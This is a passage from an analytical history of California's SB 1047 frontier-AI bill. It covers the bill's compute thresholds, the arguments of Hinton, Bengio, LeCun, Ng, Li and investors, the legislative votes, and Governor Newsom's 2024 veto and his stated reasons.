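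Even in July, the bill's duties fell on developers, and someone who modified a covered model became a developer only by passing the fine-tuning threshold. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore wrong about start-ups that build on other companies' models when it wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would come under the law. The firm also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as evidence of the bill's reach, but that figure applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and no covered model existed.

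### Limits of the compute threshold

In the same letter, Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computation used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, training runs would grow from 10^25 operations to 10^26 in about 20 months. The firm called it "a virtual certainty" that the bill would soon cover a large number of start-ups.

The threshold could also have missed dangerous models. If a developer trained a frontier model with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 1047 would not have required a safety protocol, an audit or a compliance statement for it. This possibility supports Newsom's objection, in his veto message, that the bill regulated models by size.

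In June 2024 the Assembly committee wrote that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, and this was one reason it let the state revise the compute threshold. But a revised threshold could not have applied before 2027, and even then the agency could not have lowered the $100 million minimum. At the same rental price as before, training a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would cost about $69 million, so only a new act of the legislature could have made it a covered model, however dangerous it turned out to be.

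## February to August 2024: the campaigns for and against SB 1047

The California Senate passed SB 1047 in May 2024 with almost no opposition. The public fight began in June, when LeCun, investors and start-up founders attacked the bill, and Hinton and Bengio became its best-known defenders. The table gives the main roll calls. Those up to July come from LegiScan's *Votes*, and the last two come from an encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

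| Date in 2024 | Body | Yes | No | No recorded vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy Committee | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 | 2 |
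| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the amended bill | 30 | 9 | 1 |

Between the full Senate's two votes on the bill, support fell only from 32 to 30, but the noes rose from 1 to 9 as the number of senators with no recorded vote fell from 7 to 1. The summer's campaign seems to have turned abstainers into opponents more often than it changed supporters' minds, even though the August amendments had made the bill milder.

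### The sponsors and their experts

Wiener had the idea for the bill after attending "salons" in San Francisco in 2023 where researchers, entrepreneurs and philosophers discussed AI, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. He wrote it with input from the Center for AI Safety, which had organised that year's statement on extinction. The center's lobbying arm became one of the bill's three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that promote a bill and help to draft it. The others were Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action, which supported the bill because it feared concentrated power. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both the cloud computing and the large models that smaller firms needed, and it wanted rules against price discrimination. Fear of concentrated power was also LeCun's main reason for opposing the bill.

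In the spring, California's Senate Judiciary Committee listed 41 organisations in favour of SB 1047 and nine against. The supporters were mostly AI safety groups and small technology firms, and the opponents were all business associations. Neither list included Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Meta or Andreessen Horowitz.

Hinton and Bengio nevertheless appeared early in the bill's official record. The Center for AI Safety quoted the 2023 extinction statement in its case for the bill, and in June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named both men among the statement's signatories, describing them as the most cited AI researchers and the "godfathers" of modern AI. The committee cited them on the dangers of AI, since the statement took no position on any bill. By 15 July, when Goldman surveyed the dispute, both men supported SB 1047 itself.

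### LeCun, Ng and the investors

Andrew Ng made the opponents' most influential argument in early June. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), he compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, he wrote, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. He wanted legislators to regulate the products built with AI models rather than the models themselves.

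The comparison makes clear why a model's maker can't foresee all its uses, but it fits SB 1047 less well, because the bill dealt with catastrophic harms and the precautions a developer took against them. Ng also acknowledged that nobody knew how to stop people from removing an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and that users could get around the safeguards on closed models too. He concluded that no developer could promise safety. Bengio had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same weakness in 2023, when he told the Senate that developers should test models before releasing them.

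Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had testified to the US Senate beside Sam Altman, answered Ng almost at once. In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047* (2024), he preferred to compare AI with explosives, which also have good and bad uses but which companies can't legally sell to just anyone. Each comparison assumes the point in dispute, since a motor is harmless until someone builds a weapon around it and explosives are dangerous from the start. Marcus was more persuasive when he asked which of the bill's requirements would stifle anyone who could afford a $100 million training run. Ng gave no answer in his article about the costs of testing or annual reports. His real objection was to liability, which was more uncertain.

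The same month, LeCun asked on X whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", Lovely reports. He predicted that start-ups would "just die" without open models and called the prospect "pretty apocalyptic". On 12 July he praised Ng's "excellent argument" against the "ignominious" bill, which he said would "essentially kill open source AI". Hetzner (2024) reproduces that post in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*.

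The bill would not have affected any open model available on 12 July. Eleven days later Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A successor would have needed 2.6 times as much computation to reach the bill's threshold. At the growth rate that Andreessen Horowitz cited, 4.1-fold a year, training runs would grow that much in about eight months. LeCun was therefore right that the bill would soon matter to Meta's open models. To conclude that it would "kill" them, he also had to assume that the models could not pass Meta's own safety tests, or that Meta's lawyers would not trust a court to accept those tests.

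His question about California's technology industry had less basis. The bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its headquarters to Texas.

The investors ran a broader campaign. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website urging people to write to legislators. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, led a letter that more than 140 start-ups signed, according to From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and universities launched by IBM and Meta, had warned in May that the bill would burden open-source developers and make start-ups more dependent on proprietary systems. Wiener published a letter accusing Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". He told Goldman that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". An organiser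 at Encode Justice said he had not expected such a large counter-offensive.

Some critics talked to Wiener. Ng gave him feedback by telephone but thought the later changes to the bill ignored it. Ng said he would welcome other laws, such as one against non-consensual deepfake pornography. Wiener replied that other bills already dealt with deepfakes and discrimination, and that one bill could not do everything.

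The companies' positions on SB 1047 bear on LeCun's earlier charge that safety rules were a form of regulatory capture. Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI joined them in August, saying the federal government should handle serious AI risks. Microsoft told Lovely that it was neutral but preferred a national law, and Anthropic asked for extensive changes before giving its hesitant approval. The main exception was Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building models large enough for the bill to cover. He endorsed it on 26 August, calling the decision "a tough call". The other companies' reluctance is strong evidence that the biggest developers did not write the bill for their own benefit, although a rule that large companies dislike can still hurt small ones more.

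### The "doomsday cult" remark

LeCun also attacked the people behind the bill, but the surviving account of his best-known insult is unreliable. According to *Yann LeCun Labels California SB1047 Author as "Doomsday Cult Master"*, published on the website Creati.ai on 1 July 2024, LeCun had revealed that the bill's author was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a "doomsday cult master" who posed as the director of an academic think tank.

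The website must have the wrong name. Wiener wrote the bill, and Weiss-Blatt is a media researcher known for criticising what she calls "AI panic", which puts her on LeCun's side. The description fits Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile article, calls him the bill's "intellectual driving force". LeCun was probably sharing something Weiss-Blatt had written about Hendrycks, and the website confused her with the person she was writing about. That mistake also makes the website's report poor evidence of LeCun's exact words.

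Whatever his exact words were, calling the center a cult did not answer the case for the bill. Legislators could judge the bill's text without trusting Hendrycks, and its supporters included an ironworkers' union council as well as people who feared extinction. Hendrycks was also dismissive. He told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content", which gave him a reason to ignore their better objections. Wiener accepted several of those objections in August. Hendrycks argued more strongly in the same interview that companies were already testing their models under President Biden's executive order, but a future administration could rescind it. President Trump did so in January 2025.

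### Hinton's statement

Hinton supported the bill in a statement that Wiener's staff included in press releases. He said that 40 years earlier, when he was training the first version of the algorithms behind tools like ChatGPT, nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would progress. He called the bill's approach "very sensible" and said it was critical to have "legislation with real teeth". He added that California was a natural place to start because the technology had taken off there.

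The statement doesn't discuss any of the bill's clauses, so its value to the campaign came from who made it. Hinton's admission about his own foresight can support either side. If the field's founders did not foresee its progress, legislators have reason both to prepare for more surprises and to doubt the founders' current forecasts, including Hinton's.

Hinton did not mention open weights when he supported SB 1047, although six months earlier he had compared their release to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack. The bill was much milder than that comparison would suggest, and by supporting it he accepted that companies could still publish large models if they took reasonable care.

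### The letter of 7 August

Hinton and Bengio made a fuller case with Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell in a letter to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". TIME received the letter exclusively, three weeks before the Assembly vote.

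The professors first pointed out that the bill created no licensing system, did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model, relied on the companies' own risk assessments, and did not impose strict liability. This was accurate, and supporting a bill without licensing was a considerable retreat for Bengio, who had asked the US Senate for licences a year earlier. The letter also called the bill "remarkably light-touch", which seems at odds with Hinton's demand for a law with teeth. Both descriptions fairly fit SB 1047, because it imposed few duties but let the state enforce them.

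The professors also warned that people could use AI to attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons, and that companies were building agents able to act without human direction. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought catastrophic ones could appear within years. Some investors had dismissed such fears as science fiction. The professors replied that if the investors were right, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing the harms. This answers the objection about damages, because a company that is sure no catastrophe will happen should expect to pay none. But the company would still have to pay for tests, audits and lawyers, so the complaint about compliance costs is left unanswered.

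The professors then gave five reasons why the bill would not drive start-ups away:

- It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. This was true, but it did not address LeCun's worry about start-ups that build on such models.
- The large developers had already promised to take many of the same measures. That suggests the extra cost would be modest. But a company can interpret or revise its own promise, whereas a court would interpret the law.
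- European and Chinese rules were stricter. For Europe this was right about coverage, because the AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models start at a tenth of SB 1047's compute threshold.
- The bill applied wherever a company had its headquarters, and no large company would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy. This was the best answer to LeCun's question about California's technology industry. A company can still withhold a single product, however, as Meta later did when its Llama 4 licence excluded Europeans from the multimodal models.
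- Safety checks would increase public confidence in AI. The professors offered no evidence that they would.

The letter also compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which industry and government had made safe together, and cited Boeing as a warning about self-regulation. It said that AI systems that could cause catastrophes faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers". This was true of rules written specifically for AI, but ordinary negligence law already applied to AI companies, as Wiener often pointed out, and it allowed victims to sue in cases that his bill did not cover.

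The professors' support for whistleblower protection needed fewer assumptions. Employees at some frontier companies had called their employers' work "reckless", and protecting such people makes sense whether the chance of catastrophe is large or small. The constitutional argument was also solid. Congress was deadlocked, and in June the Supreme Court had ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The ruling made it harder for federal agencies to extend old laws to AI, so a state had more reason to write a new one.

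The letter never mentions open source or open weights, though its signatories included Hinton, who called releasing large models "crazy", and Lawrence Lessig, a founder of Creative Commons. Leaving the subject out made the letter easier for all four to sign, but it left LeCun's central objection unanswered.

### Li and Bengio in Fortune

Fei-Fei Li published her case against the bill in Fortune on 6 August, the day before the professors' letter. She argued that it would harm the people with the fewest resources, such as students, academics and small developers who work with large open models. She wanted a "moonshot mentality", with more public investment in AI. She wrote of the shutdown duty, "This kill switch will devastate the open-source community." That was probably wrong even about the July text, which did not require developers to shut down copies outside their control. Her concern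 about academics was better founded, because their access to frontier models depends on companies' willingness to publish the weights.

Bengio (2024) replied to Li in the same magazine on 15 August, in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He praised her research, agreed with her about the moonshot and said that he too would prefer a federal law. He repeated much of the letter and added that, with legal duties in place, a careful firm would no longer lose ground to a competitor that broke its promises.

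Bengio reassured companies that the bill relied on their own assessments of risk, then wrote that society could not let corporations "grade their own homework". Outside audits and the attorney general's power to sue partly resolve this contradiction. But the company would still choose the tests, and Bengio did not say how an auditor should treat a badly designed protocol that the company had followed faithfully.

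Unlike the letter, his article dealt with open source directly. He called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but did not think openness was good in all circumstances. His example was an open model that people were using on a massive scale to make child pornography. The developer forbade this in its terms of use but could not take the model back. He wrote that developers of open models much more advanced than those of 2024 would have to do more to comply with SB 1047 than forbid illegal use in the licence. He welcomed the limit on the shutdown duty, which he said made compliance possible for open-source developers. He argued that a democratic process should decide how much risk to accept, rather than "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident".

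The example shows the problem with irrevocable releases, but not that California needed this bill, which would not have covered the model or counted the abuse as a critical harm. Bengio was more candid about the burden on open developers than Wiener, who stressed how light the requirements were. Bengio accepted that they would weigh more heavily on advanced open models and thought this justified. Bengio and LeCun therefore agreed that the bill would constrain open release, but disagreed about whether it should.

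Bengio also hoped for "additional key amendments" to meet industry's concerns. Wiener announced most of the August amendments that same day.

### "Godfathers" and citation counts

Senator Wiener's campaign drew on Hinton's and Bengio's standing. When the Assembly passed the bill, Wiener's office announced that its supporters included the two "most cited AI researchers of all time", and called them the "Godfathers of AI". The office used the same sentence after the final Senate vote. Both releases said that Bengio had published his Fortune article "today", although it was about two weeks old by then, so the staff had evidently copied the passage from one announcement to the next.

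The slogan left out LeCun, so a reader of the press releases could have thought that the field's founders were unanimous. TIME was fairer, and named LeCun as the third godfather and an opponent of the bill. Fortune introduced Li's article against the bill as the work of the "Godmother of AI".

Citation counts and the Turing Award are good evidence of expertise in neural networks, but weak evidence that someone knows whether $100 million was the right threshold or how a California judge would interpret "reasonable care". Lessig, a lawyer whom the slogan did not mention, was better qualified to judge those questions.

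### Interests on both sides

Each side spent much of the summer scrutinizing the other's financial interests. LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed the bill and was about to train open models large enough to fall under it. But he had favored regulating the uses of AI since before Llama existed.

Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's new start-up, which was worth about $1 billion. Lovely points out that Li's Fortune article did not disclose this. The omission was significant because the firm was leading the campaign against the bill and her article repeated some of its arguments. None of this proves that the investment shaped her views, and her concern for university research was consistent with her long-standing requests for public computing power. Fortune did disclose, at the end of Bengio's article, that Wiener's office had "facilitated" it.

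On the other side, the Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, which was funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Opponents saw this as proof that a small movement, effective altruism, was writing California's laws. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things". Critics could also allege a financial motive, since Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who funded other groups on the list, had invested in Anthropic. But sponsors with that motive should have wanted what Anthropic wanted, and Anthropic spent July trying to weaken the bill.

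Hendrycks had the most direct conflict of interest among the sponsors. He advised xAI and had co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for weaknesses and might have gained customers from a law that required safety tests. After opponents raised this, he gave up his equity, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill. That removed the financial interest, but he should have done it before his organisation began to lobby.

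Hinton and Bengio had less at stake. Hinton backed CuspAI, a start-up that uses AI to design materials and was far below the bill's thresholds, and Bengio had not yet founded LawZero. They were especially useful to the bill's supporters because opponents could not easily claim that either would profit from it.

The evidence for coordination is clearer among the supporters. Wiener's office helped place Bengio's article, Bengio appeared with Wiener on Sam Harris's podcast, and Bengio and Hinton signed a joint letter timed for the Assembly vote. Such coordination is normal in a legislative campaign. Both men had held their views since 2023, so it does not suggest that either was repeating someone else's opinions.

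LeCun's links to the organised opposition were looser. His employer, Meta, had helped launch the AI Alliance and had Marc Andreessen on its board, and LeCun publicly praised Ng. But he made his best-known attacks in his own posts, and no public evidence shows him planning them with Andreessen Horowitz or the Alliance. The firms and founders, by contrast, did work from shared texts. One open letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, repeats almost word for word a long sentence that Goldman quotes from Andreessen Horowitz. LeCun is better described as a prominent, independent ally of the investors than as their spokesman.

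### The August votes

The bill's most damaging opponents in August may have been Democrats in Congress. Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Nancy Pelosi, all from the San Francisco Bay Area, opposed it even though a fellow Democrat had written it. Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", KQED reports, and cited Li as an authority. Li was a more convenient expert for a Californian politician than LeCun because she worked at Stanford and her connection with Andreessen Horowitz was much less widely known than his job at Meta. Astral Codex Ten suggested that Andreessen Horowitz had attracted most of the attention online but might not have had the most political influence.

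The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the amended bill along party lines. It won 48 votes on the floor, seven more than it needed. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, among those in favour. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day and sent the bill to Newsom, who had until the end of September to sign or veto it.

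## September 2024: the governor's decision

Gavin Newsom commented on the scientists' warnings three months before SB 1047 reached his desk. At a state conference on AI in San Francisco on 29 May 2024, he said it was "a different environment" when the inventors of a technology, "the godmothers and fathers", were asking for regulation. He also warned that over-regulation could put California "in a perilous position", and he deflected a question about the bill (White 2024, *Gavin Newsom warns against perils of over-regulating AI*).

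"Fathers" presumably meant Hinton and Bengio, though Newsom did not name them. The press calls Fei-Fei Li the "godmother of AI." She appeared with Newsom that day and was not asking for this kind of regulation. Courthouse News' *California governor holds 'fireside chat' about AI* reports that she worried a bill based on model size would hurt smaller developers and protect big companies. She also called human extinction more science fiction than reality, and was more concerned about disinformation, bias and privacy. The other guest, Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley, wanted AI to be open source instead of proprietary.

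Li and Chayes already had an official connection to the governor. In a 2023 executive order, he had told state agencies to seek a partnership with Stanford and Berkeley, and the institutions the two women led helped host the conference (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit*, 2024). Hinton and Bengio, who both worked in Canada, had no comparable role.

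### The employees' letter

On 9 September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such risks. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* lists among the signatories Hinton, the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people.

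The employees were well placed to judge whether the tests were practical, and those at OpenAI, Google and Meta contradicted their own companies. But they chose to sign and were a small share of the companies' staff, so the letter can't show what most AI engineers thought.

LeCun replied on X two days later that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed their "inexperience, naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be", and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead", VentureBeat reported. Engineers may well overrate their own company's progress, but that doesn't explain the support of Hinton, who didn't work for an AI company. LeCun also didn't answer the employees' point about testing. If he was right about slow progress, the companies would find nothing alarming in the tests and would lose only the cost of running them.

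Hinton had backed the bill by mid-July and had signed the letter that Bengio and colleagues sent to Newsom on 7 August. The governor therefore had more than seven weeks to consider Hinton's endorsement. VentureBeat presented Hinton's support as new, and other accounts also mistakenly date it from September.

### The last weeks of lobbying

Business groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. On 6 September a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained of "unrealistic guarantees" and of liability "regardless of culpability". Since August the bill had required only reasonable care, so neither phrase described it. The National Venture Capital Association (2024) also requested a veto on 12 September.

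NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) made a better argument. It accepted that supporters had amended the bill in good faith, but objected that the bill still regulated "model development instead of misuse", a distinction LeCun had been making since 2021. Meta also hosted events in San Francisco to rally start-ups against the bill, according to a press extract in the National Organization for Women's *In Dreamforce ‘stunt,’ Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*.

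On the other side, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainers asked Newsom to sign the bill and not to stand up only for "a few Silicon Valley giants", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. They wrote that many leading engineers and academics had warned of the danger, Government Technology reported. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, said in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten that some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk and supported the bill anyway. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reports that the sponsors counted more than 4,000 supporters who called the governor's office that month.

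The Democrats who opposed the bill were harder for Newsom to ignore. They included Nancy Pelosi, who was close to him, and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Zoe Lofgren wrote to him and personally urged state legislators to reject the bill, according to Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a legal column in Communications of the ACM, reports that she argued laws should deal with demonstrated harms, such as deepfakes and discrimination, before hypothetical ones, and that she thought the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill's technical requirements.

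Newsom used a similar distinction on 17 September at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference. He said he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, and added, "I can't solve for everything." TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) reported that he was concerned about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", which was also LeCun's main objection. But Newsom also suggested that people had exaggerated how much the bill would disrupt the industry overnight. He was more worried that California would lose its lead after several years of wrong bills.

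Newsom described listening backstage as two AI leaders, whom he did not name, argued over whether he should sign. He told the Los Angeles Times that the decision on such a bill depended on how persuasive "the last person on the call was". The remark may have been a joke, but it also suggests he did not feel able to settle the technical dispute himself.

Gamblers took the Dreamforce remarks as a sign that Newsom would veto the bill. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, reports in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that its chances on the betting site Polymarket fell from 46% to 20% that day. He adds that the share prices of big technology companies barely moved, either then or after the veto, and infers that the bill was no serious threat to the industry. The share prices are reasonable evidence about Nvidia, whose sales would suffer if AI development slowed, but they are little evidence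 about the universities and small open-source developers that LeCun said he was defending, because those have no share price.

### The reasons in the veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His first objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so the law could give the public "a false sense of security".

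None of the bill's leading opponents had asked for this. Li had criticised regulation by size because she feared for small developers, while LeCun and Ng wanted fewer duties on model makers. Astral Codex Ten wrote that no one had opposed the bill for leaving out small models. The objection was technically sound, though, and Wiener's March text had partly addressed it by also covering smaller models of similar ability.

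The bill's supporters ridiculed Newsom for vetoing it on the grounds that it was too weak. A more charitable reading of his objection is that, if size is a poor guide to danger, the bill would burden developers of large models without making anyone much safer. On that reading, he was not asking for a stricter law, and his objection is consistent with his concern for innovation. But he did not explain why regulating the largest models first would be worse than regulating none.

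His next reason came much closer to LeCun and Ng's case for regulating applications. He complained that the bill ignored whether an AI system worked in "high-risk environments", took part in critical decisions or used sensitive data. Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana, two reporters whom Mowshowitz quotes, point out that a small model may handle medical records or an electrical grid while a large one answers customers' questions.

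Newsom misdescribed the bill when he wrote that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions". Its safety duties fell on the model's developer, not on a shop that used the model to answer customers. Rules based on where companies deploy AI also do little to stop someone from fine-tuning a downloaded model to help make a weapon, which was the bill's main concern.

Newsom also thought the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He presumably meant that researchers should measure successive models and project what later ones will be able to do. Lofgren had asked for similar evidence, and Ng quoted the phrase with approval after the veto. It also fit LeCun's view that the employees were misjudging this trajectory. Yet Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". The two positions are consistent if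 tests can reveal dangerous abilities before anyone uses them. But SB 1047 would have required developers to run such tests and keep the results, so the veto deprived the state of a source of the evidence he wanted.

Newsom also wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. The final bill was fairly flexible, since developers would write their own safety plans and the state could update the compute thresholds. Its fixed $100 million minimum was a weakness, but he did not mention it.

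Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters that there was a problem to solve. Like Hinton and Bengio, and unlike LeCun, he accepted that the threat of a catastrophe justified adopting safety rules before one occurred. He also wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, whereas OpenAI and Lofgren had wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

The veto message does not mention open source, liability, start-ups or the shutdown duty, even though Newsom had made open source his main example at Dreamforce 12 days earlier. He had just signed AB 2013, which requires developers, from 2026, to publish information about their training data. Mowshowitz points out that the law has no exemption for open models, and thinks it probably also covers people who fine-tune them. Most of those people would have had no duties under SB 1047. If Newsom's main concern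 had been to spare open-source developers paperwork, he would have had reason to hesitate over AB 2013.

The bill's opponents nevertheless welcomed the veto for their own reasons. Meta said the bill would have broken California's "long tradition of fostering open-source development", according to The Verge. Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia" to dominate instead of big technology companies. Her reason seems to conflict with Newsom's, since he had criticised the bill for leaving smaller models alone.

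### The advisers and Wiener's reply

The same day, Newsom announced that Li, Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar would help the state develop "workable guardrails". Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The three were to focus on the trajectory analysis that Newsom had found missing from the bill, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). Their report came out in June 2025.

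Li and Chayes had both opposed SB 1047, partly because they feared that researchers would lose access to advanced open models. Newsom's announcement named none of the bill's prominent scientific supporters. Teri Olle, whose organisation had co-sponsored the bill, told Politico it was "ironic" to entrust safety rules to people who had been so outspoken against the bill. Li answered that it would be ironic to leave out the experts who were building AI. She said that if founding a start-up was a conflict of interest, then the big companies that had long had the most say in technology policy had one too. Her answer was a good defence of her own inclusion but did not explain why none of the bill's supporters had been included.

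Newsom also signed SB 896, which required California's emergency services office to assess how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including through events with mass casualties. This suggests that his concern about catastrophes was sincere and not just a courtesy to Wiener. But the law gave the work to state agencies and did not require developers to make their models safer.

Senator Scott Wiener complained that, according to Newsom, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis, since leading AI experts had helped to write it. This was a weak answer, because the experts' eminence is not evidence that the thresholds were right. The release again cited Hinton's and Bengio's support.

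Wiener's complaint about procedure was stronger. He said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while the bill could still be changed, and he told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office during the legislative process (KQED's *California Blinks*). If Newsom had wanted the bill to cover smaller models, his staff could have asked for an amendment. Wiener had little hope of an override, which requires two-thirds of both houses. The bill had won 30 of the Senate's 40 votes, three more than an override requires, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short.

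### Explaining the veto

Newsom's record made a veto likely before most of the September lobbying began. In 2023 he vetoed a union-backed bill to require human operators in heavy self-driving trucks, and in May 2024 he said he did not want to "cede this space" to other states or countries. But he did not always side with technology companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* reports that in 2024 he signed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children, despite opposition from trade groups representing Meta and Google. He was more willing to regulate a specific, visible harm than the development of a technology, and his complaint about deployment fits that pattern.

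Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blames the veto on an industry pressure campaign, and there is good evidence that the bill's opponents had access to Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and confidant of Newsom, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Ron Conway, an investor who reportedly lobbied hard against the bill, had given $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's 2021 recall. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying California's government in the first half of 2024, though this also covered dozens of other policies.

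Access and donations do not prove that Newsom vetoed the bill because of money. Conway had invested in both Anthropic, which hesitantly supported the bill, and OpenAI, which opposed it, so even his financial interest is unclear. Newsom also had a public reason to listen to the industry, because California's income-tax revenue swings widely with the fortunes of technology companies. The veto is consistent with either protecting the budget or repaying donors. He did not oppose every rule on frontier developers. Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025) reported that in September 2025 he signalled support for more regulation of AI companies and said a bill on his desk "strikes the right balance".

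Party politics probably mattered too, though its role is clearer in Pelosi's case than in Newsom's. Many people saw Pelosi's opposition to the bill as an attempt to weaken Wiener, who was expected to compete with her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Her opposition made it easier for Newsom to veto a fellow Democrat's bill. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that a governor considering a run for president would be afraid to anger technology donors. Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee in September 2024, so any run by Newsom was years away. But by May 2026 he was preparing for a probable bid, according to *Newsom Is Trying to Have It Both Ways on AI* (Smith, 2026).

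Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording the bill's supporters had worked out with Ball. But few voters had thought much about the subject, so Newsom risked more by angering the bill's organised opponents than by disappointing its supporters.

Ng wrote *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* within days of the veto. In it he thanked LeCun as "a powerful advocate for open research and open source", and Li and her Stanford institute for having "connected with politicians". He also credited Garry Tan, Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who had organised much of the opposition. Ng had taken part in the campaign and was thanking his allies, so his list is better evidence of who fought the bill than of who persuaded Newsom.

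The difference between his descriptions of LeCun and Li matches other evidence. Li had appeared with Newsom, who chose her as an adviser, and Pelosi had cited her. No public record shows LeCun discussing the bill with Newsom. LeCun's preference for regulating applications appears in the veto message, but Newsom had also heard it from Ng and the trade groups, so nobody can trace it to LeCun in particular.

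LeCun may have mattered more by making the scientists' disagreement visible. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told KQED that many people in Sacramento could not predict the bill's effects and may have thought a veto safer. If all three laureates had supported the bill, Newsom would have found it harder to say the bill lacked a scientific basis. He would still have faced the same donors, the same opposition from Pelosi, and the same advice from Li.

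## Hinton and Bengio in the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring

In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, news outlets reported that OpenAI planned to end its charity's control of its business. The plan gave the bill's supporters another way to pursue binding safety duties, because charity law already applied to OpenAI and two state attorneys general could enforce it without a new statute. Hinton backed three public interventions against the plan. Bengio probably joined none of them, although one news report named him as a signatory of the best-known letter.

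### A charity in control of a company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Musk contributed $38 million in the early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

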